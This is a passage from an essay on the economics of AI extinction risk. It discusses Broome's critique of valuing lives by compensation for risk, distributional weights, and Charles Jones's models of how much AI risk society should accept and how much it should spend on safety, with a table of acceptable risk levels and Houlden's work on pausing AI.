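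The 2023 edition of A-4 had also let agencies use distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. Such weights would matter a great deal for a global risk. In 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a report in which the value of a life rose in proportion to national income. Poor countries objected that this made one American worth about 20 Indians, and the argument went on for months. Broome says that the report had been misunderstood, since it allowed for weights that would give lives equal value. EPA applied no such weights in its 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions, and valued one Swiss life about as much as 20 Bangladeshi lives.

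An international analysis of AI risk that added up unweighted WTP would face the same objection. Broome proposes setting the weights so that a year of healthy life counts equally for everyone. In an analysis of AI, these weights would make a gain to wealthy shareholders count for less, and a 5% risk of death count about the same for a poor person as for a rich one of the same age and health. This would require analysts to compare people's wellbeing openly, which Broome thinks they already do in every cost-benefit analysis without admitting it.

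### Victims whom nobody can name

In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) attacks valuing lives by adding up the compensation people require for small risks. A person who knows that a project will kill them immediately would not accept any sum, because they could not use the money. If an analyst values losses by the compensation they require, one certain death makes the project's cost infinite. Economists avoid this by asking people about a small risk before anyone knows who will die, when everyone would still accept a finite sum.

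Broome thinks this method takes advantage of people's ignorance. Suppose a government wants to close the only treatment centre for a rare and fatal disease, and the test results that identify the patients are in a sealed box. While the box stays shut, everyone would accept a modest sum for a small risk of death, so the closure passes the cost-benefit test. Once someone opens it, the patients would refuse any sum and the closure fails however large its benefits, even though the same people die either way. The method would also rank a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person.

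The government knows that somebody will die and that whoever it is would have refused, so not knowing the victims' names doesn't excuse it.

Broome thinks some fatal projects do enough good to justify a death. He compares money to roses. No number of roses would compensate a person for a serious loss, but that only makes roses a bad measure of serious losses. Similarly, a project that fails a compensation test might still be right, and we can't use the test to find out. Under Jones's utility function, no payment would compensate the public for the 10% risk, which is a reason to judge the project in some other way.

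The part of the argument about names doesn't apply to extinction. If an AI system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, a sealed box would contain either the word "everyone" or the words "no one", not a list of victims. The government doesn't know that anyone would have refused every offer, because there is a 95% chance that nobody dies and everyone keeps the money. Broome's objection applies in full to a project certain to kill 5% of Americans, or 17 million people, although each person faces the same risk in both cases.

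Valuing each outcome separately doesn't rescue the objection, because it would rule out almost everything. The cost would be infinite if everyone dies and zero if no one does, so even a one in a trillion chance of everyone dying would have an infinite expected cost, just as a 5% chance would. People would also have time to spend the money before a catastrophe ten years away. With logarithmic utility, about $9 billion a year could compensate even someone certain to die in ten years.

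The complaint still holds for ignorance that someone could remove. In one of Broome's examples, the government knows who is ill and doesn't tell them, so that it can compensate them cheaply. A developer could do something similar by hiding a worrying test result, or by not running the test. If the public thinks the risk is 1% when it's really 5%, each person will accept $7,600 a year instead of $84,000. Any rule that makes developers buy consent therefore gives them a reason not to look for danger, unless someone else does the testing.

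Another example is a risk too small for people to care about. If everyone ignores a 1 in 10 million chance of dying, a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and record no cost. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to about 800 expected deaths worldwide, and people might ignore it just as easily.

Broome's more recent paper gives lives a finite value by asking what society should spend to save a person, instead of what the victim would accept. If a threat will kill one random member of a group of identical people, society should spend as much to stop it as it would to save a particular member, so known and unknown victims count equally, as they did in 1978. People may still feel that it's fairer to help the person who faces certain death, which Broome treats as a separate consideration. This concern doesn't arise for an extinction risk that falls equally on everyone.

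### What to pay for safety, or what risk to accept

In his 2025 paper on AI risk, Charles Jones takes AI as coming, so people already face the risk, and he calculates their willingness to pay to reduce it. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he assumes that people start without the risk and calculates how much of it they should accept in return for faster economic growth. This is closer to willingness to accept, with growth as the compensation.

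The figures here come from the working paper of November 2023. In its simpler model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and brings a chance δ of extinction. Society should go on using AI until

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ

Suppose a year of life is initially worth about six years of consumption, as in the Covid estimates, and AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so g / δ is 10. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. With logarithmic utility it rises slowly, so society uses AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. With θ = 2, as in the 2025 paper, it rises faster, and society stops after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a total risk of 4%.

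If the yearly risk is 2%, g / δ is 5, which is below 6, so society should not start at all. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones describes these yearly risks as completely made up, so they only illustrate how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

In a second model, people face a one-time extinction risk when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, depending on the benefits AI brings.

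| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The acceptable risk is only 7.1%, even for unlimited wealth, because utility has an upper limit when θ = 2 and the average American is already at six-sevenths of it. If consumption would otherwise stay flat, reaching the limit would be worth a risk of one in seven, or 14%. Growth of 2% a year would provide part of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

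Unless utility is close to logarithmic, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, so the case for accepting a large risk rests mainly on medical progress. Jones assumes that life expectancy would rise from 100 years to 200, but a much smaller improvement also matters. By Jones's formula, if AI brought 10% growth and cut yearly mortality only from 1% to 0.9%, the acceptable risk with θ = 2 would double from 4.9% to 9.7%.

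Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the acceptable risk from AI, depending on whether AI reduces mortality. With θ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because more is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. The 91.2% figure is hard to take seriously. Almost any risk looks worthwhile in this case because the discount rate and mortality together reduce the weight on the future by 0.55% a year without AI but by only 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI count for about eleven times as much.

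These calculations avoid the conflict between Kaldor's test and Hicks's because the same average person gets the growth and bears the risk. In practice, the gains would be less equal. If ordinary people's consumption grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, the 4.9% risk in the table would fall to 3.2%. People also differ in what they have to lose. By the same formula, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 14% risk in exchange for unlimited wealth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 3.6%. Attitudes to risk differ as well. In slides from November 2025, Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are not very risk averse. If so, they would be in the top row of the table, with much of the public further down.

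The two papers are compatible at low risks. In the 2024 model, AI that brings 10% growth is worth developing at a 1% risk, leaving only the question of how much to spend on safety. At a 5% risk, with θ = 2, it is slightly too dangerous. Under the corrected 2025 model, society would spend 8.3% of GDP a year on safety and lower the risk to 3.9%, which is acceptable in the 2024 model if we ignore the cost of that spending.

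If the initial risk is 10%, the optimal spending in the corrected 2025 model is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 6.7%. Under the 2024 model, the highest risk worth accepting for 10% growth is lower than that, at 4.9%, or about 6.3% with the 2025 paper's higher consumption figure. An agency that estimated only the value of safety would therefore set a very large budget for making AI safer and miss that, under the same author's 2024 model, people would be better off without the AI. Medical progress could reverse that conclusion, so an analysis of whether to build AI needs to estimate the lives it would save as well as the lives it might take.

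Neither the 2024 cut-offs nor the 2025 budgets include the option of waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI until further work can't make it any safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a forum post that extends the simpler model, Houlden (2024) considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, when AI would bring 30% growth. The added safety outweighs the delay to growth only if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as consumption rises, and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut in risk. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but reported in August 2025 that a coding error had affected those results and that, once it was corrected, pausing was better in some cases.
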